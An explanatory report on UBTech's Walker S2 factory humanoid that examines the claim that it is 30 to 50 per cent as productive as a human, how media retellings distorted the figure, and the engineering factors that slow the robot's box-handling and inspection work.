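# UBTech's Walker S2 and the claim that it reaches 30 to 50 per cent of human productivity

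## What UBTech said, and about which robot

The Walker S2 is a two-legged humanoid robot for factory work. UBTech, a robot maker in Shenzhen, China, introduced it in July 2025 and sells it to manufacturers. According to the Financial Times, Michael Tam, the company's chief brand officer, told the newspaper in January 2026 that the Walker S2 was 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a human, and only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control.

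### The statement and its wording

The Financial Times most likely published its article between 21 and 26 January 2026. The article mentions an agreement with the aircraft maker Airbus that UBTech had announced "this week", and a Xinhua report on Shenzhen Government Online dates that announcement to 21 January. *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans, says third-largest global maker* (Ngo, 2026) quoted the article on the Vietnamese news site VnExpress on 26 January. The Irish Times reprinted the article in full on 29 January, under the title *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*.

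The article gives the 30 to 50 per cent figure, and its limit to certain tasks, in the reporter's own words. It quotes Tam directly only on two other subjects.

| Claim in the article | Attributed to | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The Walker S2 is 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a human | Tam | Paraphrase |
| This holds only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control | Tam | Paraphrase |
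| A person has to change the robot's hand for different tasks; UBTech hopes to develop a multifunctional hand in 2026 | Tam | Paraphrase |
| UBTech hopes to raise the Walker to 80 per cent of human performance by 2027 | UBTech | Paraphrase |
| Manufacturers order humanoids so as not to lose out to competitors | Tam | Partly quoted |
| Later Walkers will benefit from data that robots collect in factories now | Tam | Partly quoted |

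The missing quotation marks matter more because the article uses three different words for the comparison. It calls the robots "productive" in the sentence with the figure and "efficient" in the opening line, and refers to their "performance" in the sentence about 2027. These words can mean different things on a factory floor, and a reader cannot tell which of them Tam used. Even knowing his word might not settle much, because he was not choosing his terms carefully. In both direct quotations he says "human robots" where he plainly means humanoids.

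In a June press release for a companion robot, UBTech (2026) listed Tam as chief brand officer, president of the consumer robotics group and general manager of UWORLD, the company's new consumer line. None of these roles puts him in charge of the factory robots. He was presumably passing on the 30 to 50 per cent figure from colleagues who are, but the article names no factory, test period or number of robots behind it. Still, the figure is easier to believe than a boast would be, because it is unflattering and a brand officer has every reason to flatter the product. It seems fair to read it as an informed estimate from inside the company, and probably not a harsh one.

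### UBTech and the Walker S line

Zhou Jian founded UBTech in 2012, and the company listed its shares in Hong Kong in December 2023. For most of its history it has made educational and consumer robots. *UBTech*, a short profile from MERICS, the German research institute for China studies, singles out Alpha, a robot for education and entertainment that the company took to the IFA electronics fair in Berlin in 2017. In 2018 an Italian phone company set a world record by making 1,372 Alphas dance at once. UBTech spent 46.4 per cent of its income on research in 2023, according to a profile on Shenzhen Government Online, and 37 per cent in 2024, according to the Financial Times. The Financial Times also reports that consumer and educational robots still brought in most of the company's revenue in 2024.

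UBTech began selling large humanoids very recently. It reports them as "full-size humanoids", which it defines as robots taller than 160 cm that are neither remote-controlled nor toys. The category includes more than the Walker S2. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission reported in *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026) that the company sold 1,079 of them in 2025, an increase of 35,866 per cent on the year before, which implies that it sold three in 2024.

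UBTech's humanoids were in car plants before then, though mostly for training. The first industrial model was the Walker S. The Uncanny Squad's *Autonomous Battery-Swapping System*, an industry newsletter and not the most reliable source, says it trained on an assembly line of the electric carmaker NIO to do quality checks on parts such as door locks. Dozens of the next model, the Walker S1, went to a factory in the city of Ningbo owned by Zeekr, another electric car brand, where they sorted parts and carried boxes of about 15 kg. MERICS also lists BYD, Geely, FAW-Volkswagen and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn among the companies that have had earlier Walkers in their plants.

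The Walker S2 followed in July 2025, and UBTech announced the start of mass production and delivery on 17 November 2025. Tam gave his figure to the Financial Times about two months later, when customers had only begun to receive the robot in quantity. The figure also predates the robot's successor, the Walker S3, which UBTech unveiled on 29 November 2026, according to TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026).

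### What the Walker S2 is

UBTech's brochure lists the Walker S2 at 176 cm and 70 kg, roughly the build of an adult man. It also lists 52 degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which the joints can turn or bend. Each hand has 11. The total appears to include the hands, which would leave 30 for the legs, arms, waist and head.

For lifting, UBTech's product page gives a payload of 15 kg anywhere between the floor and a height of 1.8 metres. One hand can hold 7.5 kg, so a full load takes both. The waist turns 162 degrees to either side, which lets the robot pick up a box in front of it and set it down almost directly behind without moving its feet, something no human back can do. It also bends 90 degrees forward and 35 degrees back. (The brochure elsewhere prints a total bending range of 170 degrees, which those two limits contradict; they add up to 125, the number on the product page.)

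The Walker S2's walking speed of 2 metres per second (7.2 km/h) is a maximum, according to RobotShop's reseller listing, *UBTECH Walker S2 Industrial Humanoid Robot*. Most people walk more slowly than that, so a robot that produces half as much as a person, or less, must be losing time for some reason other than its top walking speed.

The robot has two colour cameras in its head. A neural network compares their images, taken from slightly different positions, to estimate how far away each point is. RobotShop's listing also includes fisheye cameras, force and touch sensors, and an onboard Nvidia computer. Software that UBTech calls BrainNet 2.0 and Co-Agent breaks a job into steps and coordinates several robots on one line. UBTech advertises that the robot can change its own battery within three minutes.

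Two details suggest that the Walker S2 still depends on people. RobotShop describes it as working within defined safety zones under the supervision of UBTech-certified operators. The brochure presents a dexterous hand with an array of six touch sensors, but Tam told the Financial Times that a person has to change the robot's end effector (the hand, gripper or tool at the end of its arm) when the task changes.

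### What a humanoid is for

Factories have used robots for decades, but almost none look like a person. The typical one is a single arm bolted to the floor. To set it up to stack boxes, engineers install a conveyor that brings every box to the same spot, program the arm's path from there to the pallet, and usually fence off the area. The arm then repeats the movement quickly and precisely for years. It cannot fetch a box from the next aisle, and when the product or the layout changes, someone has to reprogram it and perhaps move it.

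It also handles disorder poorly. An older article in MIT Technology Review described an idle robot arm on a packaging line at the Chinese manufacturer CIG, which wanted to replace two-thirds of its 3,000 workers with machines. According to the article, most industrial robots work properly only if every object is exactly where they are programmed to find it, so a box that arrives at an odd angle is enough to cause trouble.

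Factories are already built for people, with aisles, shelves, trolleys and workbenches that suit a body of human height with two arms. A humanoid robot could, in principle, take a person's place without any rebuilding, stacking boxes in the morning and inspecting parts on another line in the afternoon. The Financial Times reported that this mobility between production lines is the main argument of the technology's supporters. Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, told the newspaper that humanoids could be useful in factories that were not designed for automation.

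But a humanoid has to carry its own power supply, keep its balance, control many more joints and make more decisions than a bolted arm. So far, the humanoid shape has not brought the adaptability that is supposed to justify it. Notebookcheck reported in August 2026 that humanoids still struggle when an object lies at a different angle or the lighting differs from that in training, and that conventional robots are often faster, cheaper and more reliable at factory work.

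China produced 12,800 humanoids in 2025, according to MERICS's *Embodied AI*, compared with an annual output of 556,000 industrial robots, most of them fixed, single-purpose machines. Tam compared the Walker S2 only with a human worker, which may be the wrong comparison for a factory that could install an arm and a conveyor instead.

### How the claim changed in the retelling

Within days, Tam's remark was being repeated as a general fact about robots. Ngo's headline and first sentence apply the figure to humanoid robots in general, although the second sentence correctly limits it to the Walker S2 and to specific tasks. MERICS strayed further from the original in *Embodied AI*, which cites UBTech's founder as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". The founder is Zhou Jian, whom the Financial Times article does not mention. MERICS's own profile of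 UBTech correctly attributes the claim to the company and applies it to the Walker S2.

PYMNTS made the largest change. *Humanoid Robots Are Falling Short on Efficiency* attributes the finding to "industry research" cited by the Financial Times, and says it is based on metrics such as the speed of task completion, reliability and sustained output. The Financial Times article contains one executive's estimate of one robot, and no such research or metrics. Someone who read only the PYMNTS version would reasonably suppose that somebody had measured humanoids at several companies and published the results.

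Ngo puts UBTech's 2025 deliveries of factory humanoids at 1,000, while the Financial Times puts them at 500. The two figures may count different things, since Ngo's is close to the 1,079 full-size humanoids of all kinds that UBTech later reported.

Some outlets reported the claim in full. Techstrong's *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (2026), an industry report from August, gives the range as 30 to 50 per cent, names the Walker S2 and adds that the figure applies to selected tasks.

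Most headlines, though, gave only the upper end of the range, "half". The opening line of the Financial Times article invites this, because it describes the robots as "at most" half as efficient, and "at most" is easily lost. A robot needs two hours to do an hour of human work at 50 per cent productivity, and three hours and twenty minutes at 30 per cent.

Two outlets also reported productivity as speed. Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* does so in its headline, though the article itself gives the correct range and uses the word "productivity". Gadget Review's *Chinese Factories Rush to Deploy Half-Speed Robot Workers To Do Human Jobs* makes the same substitution. Slow movement may well be a large part of the gap, but a robot that moved as fast as a person and dropped every second box would also be half as productive, and it would need a different fix.

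## What "30 to 50 per cent of human productivity" can measure

Calculating a productivity ratio requires measuring the robot, measuring a person at the same job, and choosing a rule for comparing the two. The Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times gives only the result, without the weight of the boxes or the distance the robot carried them. UBTech does not appear to have published these details elsewhere.

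### What UBTech has published

UBTech's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* describes how the company's humanoids practised handling, sorting and quality inspection in factories that year. The Walker S2 stacks and unstacks bins at several heights, picks parts from racks in car plants, and pulls soft protective sleeves off bolts. For quality inspection, it checks that a kit of parts is complete, plugs and unplugs charging guns, and tests air conditioners for leaks. The announcement gives no work rate for any of these jobs, for the robot or for a person.

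Elsewhere the company has published some of the figures needed for a productivity ratio. UBTech's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* gives a 75 per cent laboratory success rate for robots loading parts into machines and unloading them, but no cycle time. 机器之心's *2026 WRC* (2026), a Chinese report on August's World Robot Conference, says that two of UBTech's wheeled Cruzr S2 humanoids sorted boxes of cosmetics at nearly 1,100 items an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds. Without a human rate for the same boxes, readers can't tell whether this is a good result. It is also unclear how many robots to count, since one picked items while the other carried bins. If one person would normally do both jobs, the fair comparison is with nearly 550 items an hour per robot.

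For quality control, the available figure is accuracy. The earlier Walker S1 inspected car logos and headlights with an accuracy above 99 per cent, according to the Belt and Road News Network. This figure doesn't measure how long each check took. Accuracy can also mislead when nearly every part is good. If one headlight in a hundred is defective, a robot that passed all of them without inspecting them would be 99 per cent accurate.

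UBTech had compared a robot with people once before. In July 2024 the Walker S Lite, a prototype 135 cm tall, spent 21 days moving materials at a factory of the carmaker Geely. *Humanoids in factories share knowledge as they learn* (Ma, 2025) put its efficiency at 20 per cent of a human worker's and mentioned slow movements and a reliance on QR codes to navigate. This figure has no published method either. Ma also reports UBTech's statement that the Walker S1 had doubled its efficiency in parts assembly at BYD. Doubling the 20 per cent to get 40, the middle of Tam's range, would be invalid because the two figures come from different jobs in different companies' factories.

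The launch of the Walker S3 in November 2026 did not fill the gap. 快科技's Chinese news report on the launch, *优必选发布全新一代人形机器人Walker S3* (2026), lists many percentages comparing the robot with its predecessor, such as a 38 per cent gain in deployment efficiency and a 22 per cent gain in hand precision, but none comparing it with a person.

### Output per hour and output per day

"Productivity" could refer to what the robot produces in an hour of work or to what it produces in a day. The hourly productivity ratio is a robot's correct output per working hour divided by a person's at the same task:

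Hourly ratio = (human cycle time ÷ robot cycle time) × (robot success rate ÷ human success rate)

Cycle time is the number of seconds needed to complete one unit of work, such as moving one box and returning for the next. The human cycle time is the numerator because a longer cycle means less output. Success rate is the share of cycles completed correctly without a person stepping in.

The daily productivity ratio is a robot's correct output per day divided by one worker's output in one shift:

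Daily ratio = hourly ratio × (robot operating hours ÷ human shift hours)

In an example with invented numbers, a person moves a box in 20 seconds and never fails, while a robot takes 50 seconds and fails in 5 per cent of cycles. The person works an eight-hour shift, and the robot works 20 hours a day.

| Comparison | Person | Robot | Robot's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes attempted per hour | 180 | 72 | 40% |
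| Boxes moved correctly per hour | 180 | 68.4 | 38% |
| Boxes moved correctly per day | 1,440 | 1,368 | 95% |

All three percentages are correct. Someone selling this robot could call it 95 per cent as productive as a worker, while an engineer deciding whether it can keep up with a conveyor would use 38 per cent. A factory that already staffs the job around the clock would use 32 per cent, because the robot moves 1,368 boxes a day and the factory's three workers move 4,320 between them.

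The formulas also slightly overstate the robot's productivity, because they count each failure as one lost box. In practice, somebody may have to walk over, pick up the box and restart the machine. The invented robot fails 72 times a day. If each failure takes a nearby worker one minute, that worker loses 72 minutes a day, enough time to move 216 boxes.

Tam probably meant output per hour. If so, a Walker S2 running 20 hours a day would produce 75 to 125 per cent of a worker's output per shift, and UBTech could have advertised it as roughly equal to a worker. If he meant output per day, the same 20 hours would imply an hourly ratio of only 12 to 20 per cent, which seems unlikely because it would be no better than the Walker S Lite's ratio in 2024, two models earlier.

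The argument is weaker if the robots ran for far fewer than twenty hours, since the two ratios are identical for a robot that works eight hours. Twenty hours may well be too high an estimate. UBTech's annual results describe 24-hour continuous operation only as a capability of the Walker S2's battery-changing system. In July 2026 the company defended the short battery life of its U1 companion robot by saying that full-size humanoids typically run for two to four hours, according to TechNode's *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four* (2026).

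### Can longer hours make up for slow work?

Kelvin Lau, the Daiwa analyst, told the Financial Times that 80 per cent of human efficiency might be enough for factories, because robots do not need breaks or holidays. He was talking about UBTech's 2027 target, but the argument applies to any hourly ratio. To match a person's eight-hour shift, a robot has to work eight hours divided by its ratio.

| Hourly ratio | Hours needed to match an eight-hour shift |
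|---|---|
| 80% | 10 |
| 50% | 16 |
| 38% | 21 |
| 30% | 27 |

At 80 per cent of human productivity, the robot needs only two extra hours to match a person's eight-hour shift, so Lau's claim looks quite modest. At 30 per cent, it would need nearly 27 hours, so it cannot match the shift within a day. The minimum for doing so is one third of human productivity, which lies inside Tam's range of 30 to 50 per cent.

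A worker's days off help the robot catch up more than breaks do. If the worker takes one hour of breaks in an eight-hour shift and the robot works straight through at 80 per cent, the robot does as much as the worker would in 6.4 hours, which is less than the seven hours the worker worked. But a worker on a five-day week works 40 hours, and even a robot at 30 per cent can match that by running about 19 hours a day, seven days a week.

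All of this assumes there is work for the robot at night and on Sundays. Some places do have it. For example, a warehouse can let bins pile up during the day and have the robot clear them by morning, and it doesn't matter if each bin takes 50 seconds. Lau's argument works well there, as long as the robot keeps running.

On a production line whose speed depends on people, a robot can't make up for being slow by working longer hours. Suppose the workers need a new box every 20 seconds. A robot at 80 per cent delivers one every 25 seconds. Either the whole line slows down, so that every worker also drops to 80 per cent, or the factory buys a second robot and leaves both idle for more than a third of the time. The line stops when the workers go home, so the robot's ability to work through the night doesn't help. Jiao Jichao, who heads UBTech's research institute, seems to accept the need for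 extra machines. He told 机器之心 that several jointly scheduled robots can meet the demands of continuous production.

If the line needs a box only once a minute, a robot that takes 50 seconds is fast enough, even though a person could do it in 20. But a well-run factory will have given that person other work for the remaining 40 seconds, so the robot replaces only part of the job.

### How engineers set the human baseline

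The example so far assumes that a person takes exactly 20 seconds. Real workers' times vary, and a company could compare its robot with the fastest person on the shift, a new recruit or an average. Industrial engineers have a standard method for deciding which time to use, called a time study.

The engineer divides the job into small steps and times a trained worker over many cycles. The engineer then judges how that worker's pace compares with a normal one, meaning a pace that a trained person could keep up for a whole shift. Multiplying the observed time by this rating gives the normal time. Adding an allowance for rest, personal needs and small delays gives the standard time, which factories use for planning. (Engineers can also build up a time without a stopwatch, from published tables of how long it takes to reach, grasp or turn.)

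The choice of baseline can change the result considerably. Suppose the worker who moved a box in 20 seconds was working 10 per cent faster than normal. The normal time is then 22 seconds, and a 15 per cent allowance raises the standard time to 25.3 seconds. Against this standard, the robot's 50-second cycle gives 51 per cent instead of 40. The standard time already includes rest, so crediting the robot separately for needing no breaks would count that advantage twice. The comparison should also include the robot's stops for batteries and faults.

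Factories commonly use another measure for machines, overall equipment effectiveness. It multiplies three fractions: the share of planned time the machine runs, its actual speed as a share of its ideal speed, and the share of its output that is good. If the factory plans to use the invented robot 24 hours a day, the robot runs for 83 per cent of that time. It works at its full intended speed and 95 per cent of its cycles succeed, so its overall equipment effectiveness is about 79 per cent.

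A score of 79 per cent would be respectable for many machines, but it doesn't compare the robot with a person, because the ideal speed is the robot's own. Replacing the robot's 50 seconds with the human's 20 reduces the score to 32 per cent, the same result as the comparison with three shifts of workers. A company could truthfully report that its robot is 79 per cent effective, and a reader could easily take this to mean that it is 79 per cent as productive as a person.

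Jiao told 机器之心 that factories care about the success rate, stable operation, maintenance costs and return on investment. These are closer to equipment effectiveness than to a ratio of robot to human output. This might be why UBTech has published so little about the human side of the comparison, since its customers can time their own workers.

### What a range can mean

Tam's range is wide. If a person takes 20 seconds to do a task and neither the person nor the robot makes mistakes, the robot takes 40 seconds at 50 per cent productivity and 67 seconds at 30 per cent. A buyer would want to know what accounts for the difference.

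The range could reflect differences between tasks. The robot might reach 50 per cent at stacking boxes and 30 per cent at quality control, or the other way round, and a customer could then give it the job it does better. The range could also reflect differences between sites, if one factory has wide aisles and identical boxes and another is cluttered. Or the same robot might vary from day to day at the same station. This would be the worst case for a customer, who would have to plan for 30 per cent and keep people ready to help.

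Failures alone could account for much of the gap between 30 and 50 per cent. A robot that works at half a person's speed and never fails has an hourly ratio of 50 per cent. If it succeeds 75 per cent of the time, the ratio falls to 37.5 per cent. UBTech reported that success rate for loading and unloading in its laboratory, which is a different job, so it is weak evidence of how often a Walker S2 drops a box.

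The range may also just reflect uncertainty. An executive whose engineers told him "about 40 per cent" might say "30 to 50" to be safe, in which case the two figures would not correspond to particular tasks or factories.

Whatever the range means, it covers only the tasks that the robot can do. Factory workers also do many tasks that it cannot, and its productivity on those is zero. If stacking and checking filled half of a worker's week, a robot that was 40 per cent as productive at both would do only 20 per cent of the worker's whole job in the same hours.

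## How the robot moves a box or checks a part, and what slows it

UBTech has published no timed breakdown of the Walker S2's work, but People's Daily Online's *Embodied intelligence makes humanoid robots smarter* (2025) describes two robots of the previous model, the Walker S1, moving boxes in a warehouse at a BYD car plant in Changsha, in central China. Each robot squatted, picked up a six-kilogram box from a tray and held it in front of its chest. It backed up, turned and took small steps towards a driverless trolley. Then it bent down, put the box on the trolley and went back to the tray for the next one.

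A person doing this job overlaps the steps, reaching for the box while still slowing down, turning while lifting, and looking for a clear spot on the trolley on the way there. A robot often has to finish one step before it can safely start the next, so every pause to measure something or steady itself adds to the cycle time.

The calculations behind such a cycle are easier to follow on a similar robot, the humanoid Tiangong 2.0 Pro. For *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks*, Fu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had it carry 5 kg boxes around a replica of a factory. It is 1.73 metres tall and weighs 74 kg, both close to the Walker S2's figures. It comes from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, and UBTech describes itself as that centre's initiator and general manager. UBTech's own software may still differ in the details.

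### Finding the box

The Walker S2's two head cameras produce slightly different images, and the closer an object is, the further it shifts from one image to the other. The shift gives the distance:

Distance = (focal length × gap between the cameras) ÷ shift

Suppose the cameras sit 6 cm apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A box one metre away then shifts by 60 pixels between the two images, and a box three metres away by 20. If the measured shift is off by half a pixel, the distance is wrong by less than a centimetre at one metre but by about 7.5 cm at three. A robot that has located a box from across the aisle therefore has to measure again when it gets close.

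The neural network's hardest task is matching each point in one image to the same point in the other. A plain plastic surface has few points to match, and a shiny one shows its reflections in different places to the two cameras. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) mentions that reflections and dust disrupt robots' perception in factories. UBTECH trains its vision software on simulated scenes with darkness, overexposure and motion blur. It reports positioning to the millimetre with 99.5 per cent accuracy, under changing light and with stacked objects, but doesn't explain what counts as a miss.

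The robot also needs to know which way the box is facing. The software that Fu and colleagues used outlines every box in the image, selects one (the nearest, for example) and estimates its pose (three numbers for position and three for orientation). UBTECH's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2024* describes estimating an object's pose by comparing the camera image with a 3D model of the object. This works for objects that engineers have modelled beforehand, so it suits a factory's standard bins, but it might not work well for a crushed carton. A person can pick up an unfamiliar box about as fast as a familiar one.

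### Planning the job

UBTech's planning software, BrainNet, has two levels. The upper level, which the company calls a "super brain", is a large model that interprets instructions, reasons about the job and checks for anomalies. The lower level, the "cerebellum", is a neural network that turns those instructions into movements in real time. Some of the computing happens close to the robots and some on remote servers.

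Co-Agent, which UBTech added for the Walker S2, works alongside BrainNet. In *优必选:深耕核心技术,练就独家本领*, a report for China's Science and Technology Daily, 叶 quotes UBTech's founder Zhou Jian as saying that Co-Agent also handles anything abnormal during the task. Without its coordination, two robots sharing a tray may reach for the same box.

The models behind this kind of planning still make mistakes that no warehouse worker would. *Thinker* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes UBTech's own planning model, which is meant to correct faults in general-purpose models. Those models confuse the robot's viewpoint with an onlooker's, and they tend to overlook the end of a video, where a robot moving boxes would find out whether the box had landed on the trolley.

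To address this, the UBTech team gave Thinker the last frame as a separate image and trained it on 200,000 files of factory handling tasks, among other data. On EgoPlan-Bench2, a test in which a model chooses the next action in first-person videos, Thinker was right 58 per cent of the time overall and 55 per cent on work-related questions. The best other model in the comparison, more than four times Thinker's size, scored 57 per cent overall.

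This weakness matters less in a fixed cycle, because engineers can set the order of the steps in advance. The robot then needs the planner mainly when something unexpected happens, such as an empty tray or a person standing in the way. When that happens, it may stand still for some time where a worker would walk round. In its 2025 results, UBTech names inaccurate spatial measurement and delayed response as core problems in moving humanoids from the laboratory to the factory. The company released a compact open version of Thinker to address both.

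### Approaching, gripping and lifting

To reach the tray, the robot builds a map from its camera images and tracks its position in it. It has to stop where both hands can reach the box. A person who stops ten centimetres short just leans forward. The Walker S2 can lean too, but its software must first find a posture that reaches the box without tipping the robot over.

Next, software chooses where on the box the hands should go and works out the joint angles that would put them there, which is called inverse kinematics. RBTX's *UBTECH Humanoid*, a reseller's listing, says the Walker S2 has seven joints in each arm. With that many joints, an arm can usually reach the same point in many ways, but some of them would make the elbow hit the edge of the tray.

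Tiangong's arms follow a path calculated in this way. UBTech has also developed Thinker-VLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. It controls both arms as they handle bins and corrects their movement along the way. The corrections help when a box has shifted slightly, but the arms can't usefully move faster than the corrections arrive.

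Once the hands touch the box, they have to squeeze hard enough to hold it. If a robot presses a box between two flat palms, friction alone carries the weight:

Force per hand = weight ÷ (2 × friction coefficient)

A 6 kg box weighs about 59 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, each hand must press with at least 74 newtons, roughly the weight of 7.5 kg, and harder if the robot lifts quickly. For a 15 kg box, each hand needs at least 184 newtons. The robot must press hard enough to stop a carton from slipping without crushing it. Hooking the fingers under a rim or handle makes this much easier, which is another reason to prefer factory bins. People adjust their grip within a fraction of a second because thousands of nerve endings in the skin detect the start of a slip. The Walker S2's hand relies on six touch sensors.

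Lifting then changes the robot's balance. A standing robot stays upright if its centre of mass is above its feet. When a 70 kg robot holds a 6 kg box 40 cm in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre moves forward by about 3 cm. With a 15 kg box, it moves by about 7 cm, a large part of the distance from the ankle to the toes. The robot has to lean back or bend differently as the weight leaves the tray.

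Fu and colleagues handle this with a neural network that sets target positions for the 12 leg joints 100 times a second. Simpler controllers in the joints adjust them toward those targets 500 times a second. The network receives no measurement of the box's weight, so a second network infers the disturbance from the last six readings of the joints and balance sensors, which cover about 60 milliseconds. The team trained the system entirely in simulation, with random pushes, slippery floors and delays of up to 50 milliseconds, then ran it on the real robot without further training.

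In its 2024 results, UBTech describes similar elements for heavy loads, including software that identifies the load and control that coordinates the whole body. A worker also has to judge the weight of a box, but does so from long experience and recovers from a bad guess with a quick step.

### Turning, walking and placing

At BYD the robots backed away from the tray before turning, presumably to keep the box and their knees clear of it. Each step then left the robot briefly on one foot with a weight in front of it. Short steps make balancing easier because they keep the centre of mass close to the supporting foot, but they also make the walk take longer. A box held at chest height hides part of the floor from cameras in the head, which is another reason to move slowly.

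The Walker S2 can avoid these steps by turning at the waist, but only if the factory puts the trolley in the right place. A quick turn would push its body the other way, and its feet would have to resist that push.

Placing the box repeats much of the first half of the cycle. The robot has to find the free spot on the trolley, line up the box and squat or bend while carrying it. If the box touched down a centimetre earlier than expected, stiff arms would push the robot backwards. In its 2024 results, UBTech mentions compliant control, which lets the arms give way on contact. When the hands release the box, the balance controller has to adapt again because the robot no longer carries the weight.

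Then the robot goes back to the tray, where the next box is in a different position from the last. If the boxes are stacked, the next one is also lower, so the robot has to squat deeper. A human worker has often spotted the next box before turning round.

### Measured speeds and success rates

Few researchers publish a time for the whole cycle. *Arcadian* (2026), which presents an open-source humanoid for research and teaching, reports one from a simulation. The robot gripped a box of about 1 kg between its forearms, backed away from a table, turned 180 degrees, walked to a rack 2.3 metres away and put the box down. This took about 26 seconds, not counting the return trip. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers 2.3 metres in less than two seconds. Even at a cautious half a metre per second, the robot would cover that distance in less than five seconds, so walking faster would save little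 time.

*HULK* (2026) tests a new balance controller on real hardware against three existing ones. According to UBTech's page on industrial applications, the original Walker S sorts two types of component within 10 seconds, picking them up and placing them where they belong.

| Task | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Box from table to rack, simulated (*Arcadian*) | 0.64 to 2.14 kg | 60 of 60 trials; about 26 seconds with a 1 kg box |
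| Carrying a payload along a set path (*HULK*) | Up to 12.25 kg | 4 of 4 trials |
| Carrying a fridge against the torso (*HULK*) | Up to 7 kg | 4 of 4 trials |
| Carrying a canister at the side (*HULK*) | Up to 6.1 kg | 4 of 4 trials |
| Pushing and pulling a cart (*HULK*) | Up to 300 kg | 5 of 6 trials |
| Sorting two types of component (UBTech, Walker S) | Not stated | Within 10 seconds |

The *HULK* trials used one standard load per task, and the maximum loads come from separate tests. Four successes out of four don't establish that the robot is reliable, because one that failed half the time would still have a one-in-16 chance of succeeding in all four. The results do show that the shape of the load matters a lot. None of the three older controllers completed a trial with the canister, though all of them could physically carry the ordinary payload.

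UBTech's 10 seconds is the only one of these times that comes from a Walker. If a person needs four seconds for the same two parts and neither makes mistakes, the robot is 40 per cent as productive at this task. That is the middle of Tam's range, but the four seconds is a guess and the robot is two models older than the Walker S2.

Some evidence also suggests that faster movement is only part of what makes the robot more productive. China Daily's *Humanoid robot serves as a quality inspector* (2024) reports that when the Walker S1 replaced the Walker S Lite at the car brand Zeekr, handling speed rose by about 25 per cent while work efficiency nearly doubled. The article doesn't define efficiency. If it means output, most of the gain must have come from something other than handling speed, such as shorter pauses or fewer failures.

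### Weak arms and hot joints

A humanoid's arms are weak for its size. The Walker S2 can carry 15 kg in its hands, but smaller robots can carry far less, and researchers have found other ways for them to move heavy boxes. In *ResMimic* (2025), a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid whose wrists can bear about 2.5 kg, carried a 4.5 kg box by holding it against its body. In *Learning a Whole-Body Pivot-Walking Gait for Heavy-Box Transport with a Humanoid* (2026), the G1 moves a box of nearly 15 kg. Lifting it would put 7.45 kg on each arm, so the robot leaves it on the floor and rocks it forward from corner to corner, as people do with a wardrobe.

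The Walker S2 can lift such a box, but heat makes it harder to do so all day. An electric motor draws more current to produce more turning force, and the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current. Counting only the load, a 15 kg box requires 2.5 times as much force as a 6 kg box and generates more than six times as much heat. The real ratios are smaller because the motor also has to support the arm's own weight. The motor also heats up while the robot stands still with the box, unless a brake or the gearing holds the joint.

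The legs have the same problem, because squatting loads the knee motors heavily. Many humanoids keep their knees bent even when walking because it makes balancing easier. UBTech said in its 2024 results that training had enabled its robots to walk with straight knees, which should reduce this load. Xinhua says that continuous factory work places heavy demands on heat management and component life. UBTech hasn't published how long the Walker S2 can carry its full load before its joints overheat, or whether it slows down to cool them.

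### Speed near people

The robot also slows down when people are close enough for it to hurt them. The energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed. A 70 kg robot carrying a 6 kg box has about 150 joules of kinetic energy at its top speed of 2 metres per second, and less than 10 at half a metre per second.

Safety standards for industrial robots don't set a single speed for working near people. One approach is to slow or stop the robot as a person comes closer. Another is to limit how hard it can strike or press on a person. Under that limit, a heavier machine generally has to move more slowly. ISO recently overhauled the main standard, ISO 10218, according to The Robot Report. The 2025 version absorbed the earlier force and pressure limits for robots that share a space with people, according to *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards* on Humanoid Liability, an anonymous website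 and so a weak source.

These rules fit a humanoid badly. A walking robot falls when someone cuts its power, possibly onto that person, whereas brakes hold a bolted arm in place. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, points out that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or stable when standing still. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) adds that, without a standard, companies using two-legged robots must bear the risk of injury and damage from falls themselves.

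ISO, the international standards body, is developing a standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels. In June 2026 it listed the standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft under consultation. A planned second part will cover how factories install and use these robots. Novanta takes part in the working group, and its *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* says the work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That would mean publication around mid-2028, while Humanoid Liability estimates 2027.

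Until then, the simplest precaution is to keep people away, which the Walker S2's safety zones presumably help to do. The robot could move as fast as its balance allows while its zone is empty. If a worker came in to fetch a bin, the robot would have to slow down or stop, which would lower its productivity. UBTech has published no working speed for either situation, so it is impossible to say how much of the productivity gap with humans is due to safety.

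### Checking a part

Inspection has a shorter cycle, and most of it involves no lifting. The robot goes to the part or waits for it to arrive, points a camera at it, finds the relevant features and compares them with what they should be. For a car badge, the software might locate the edges of the badge and the surrounding panel, calculate the distance between them and check whether it is within tolerance. The robot then reports the result and moves to the next point.

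*Embodied Intelligence for Flexible Manufacturing* (2026), a Chinese survey, lists door locks, seat belts and lamp covers among the Walker S's checks at the carmaker NIO. At Zeekr, the Walker S1 practised checking badges and lamps to the millimetre, according to People's Daily Online. UBTech also advertises visual inspection of parts on moving car lines.

Glossy paint and headlamp glass are hard to inspect by camera because they reflect their surroundings. A human inspector can tell whether a bright streak is a reflection or a scratch by tilting their head, since only a reflection moves. A robot can do the same by taking a second picture from another angle, but it has to move, steady itself and analyse the new image. On a moving line, it must also follow the car or finish before the car has passed. The robot's slight swaying can also blur the picture or shift the measurement.

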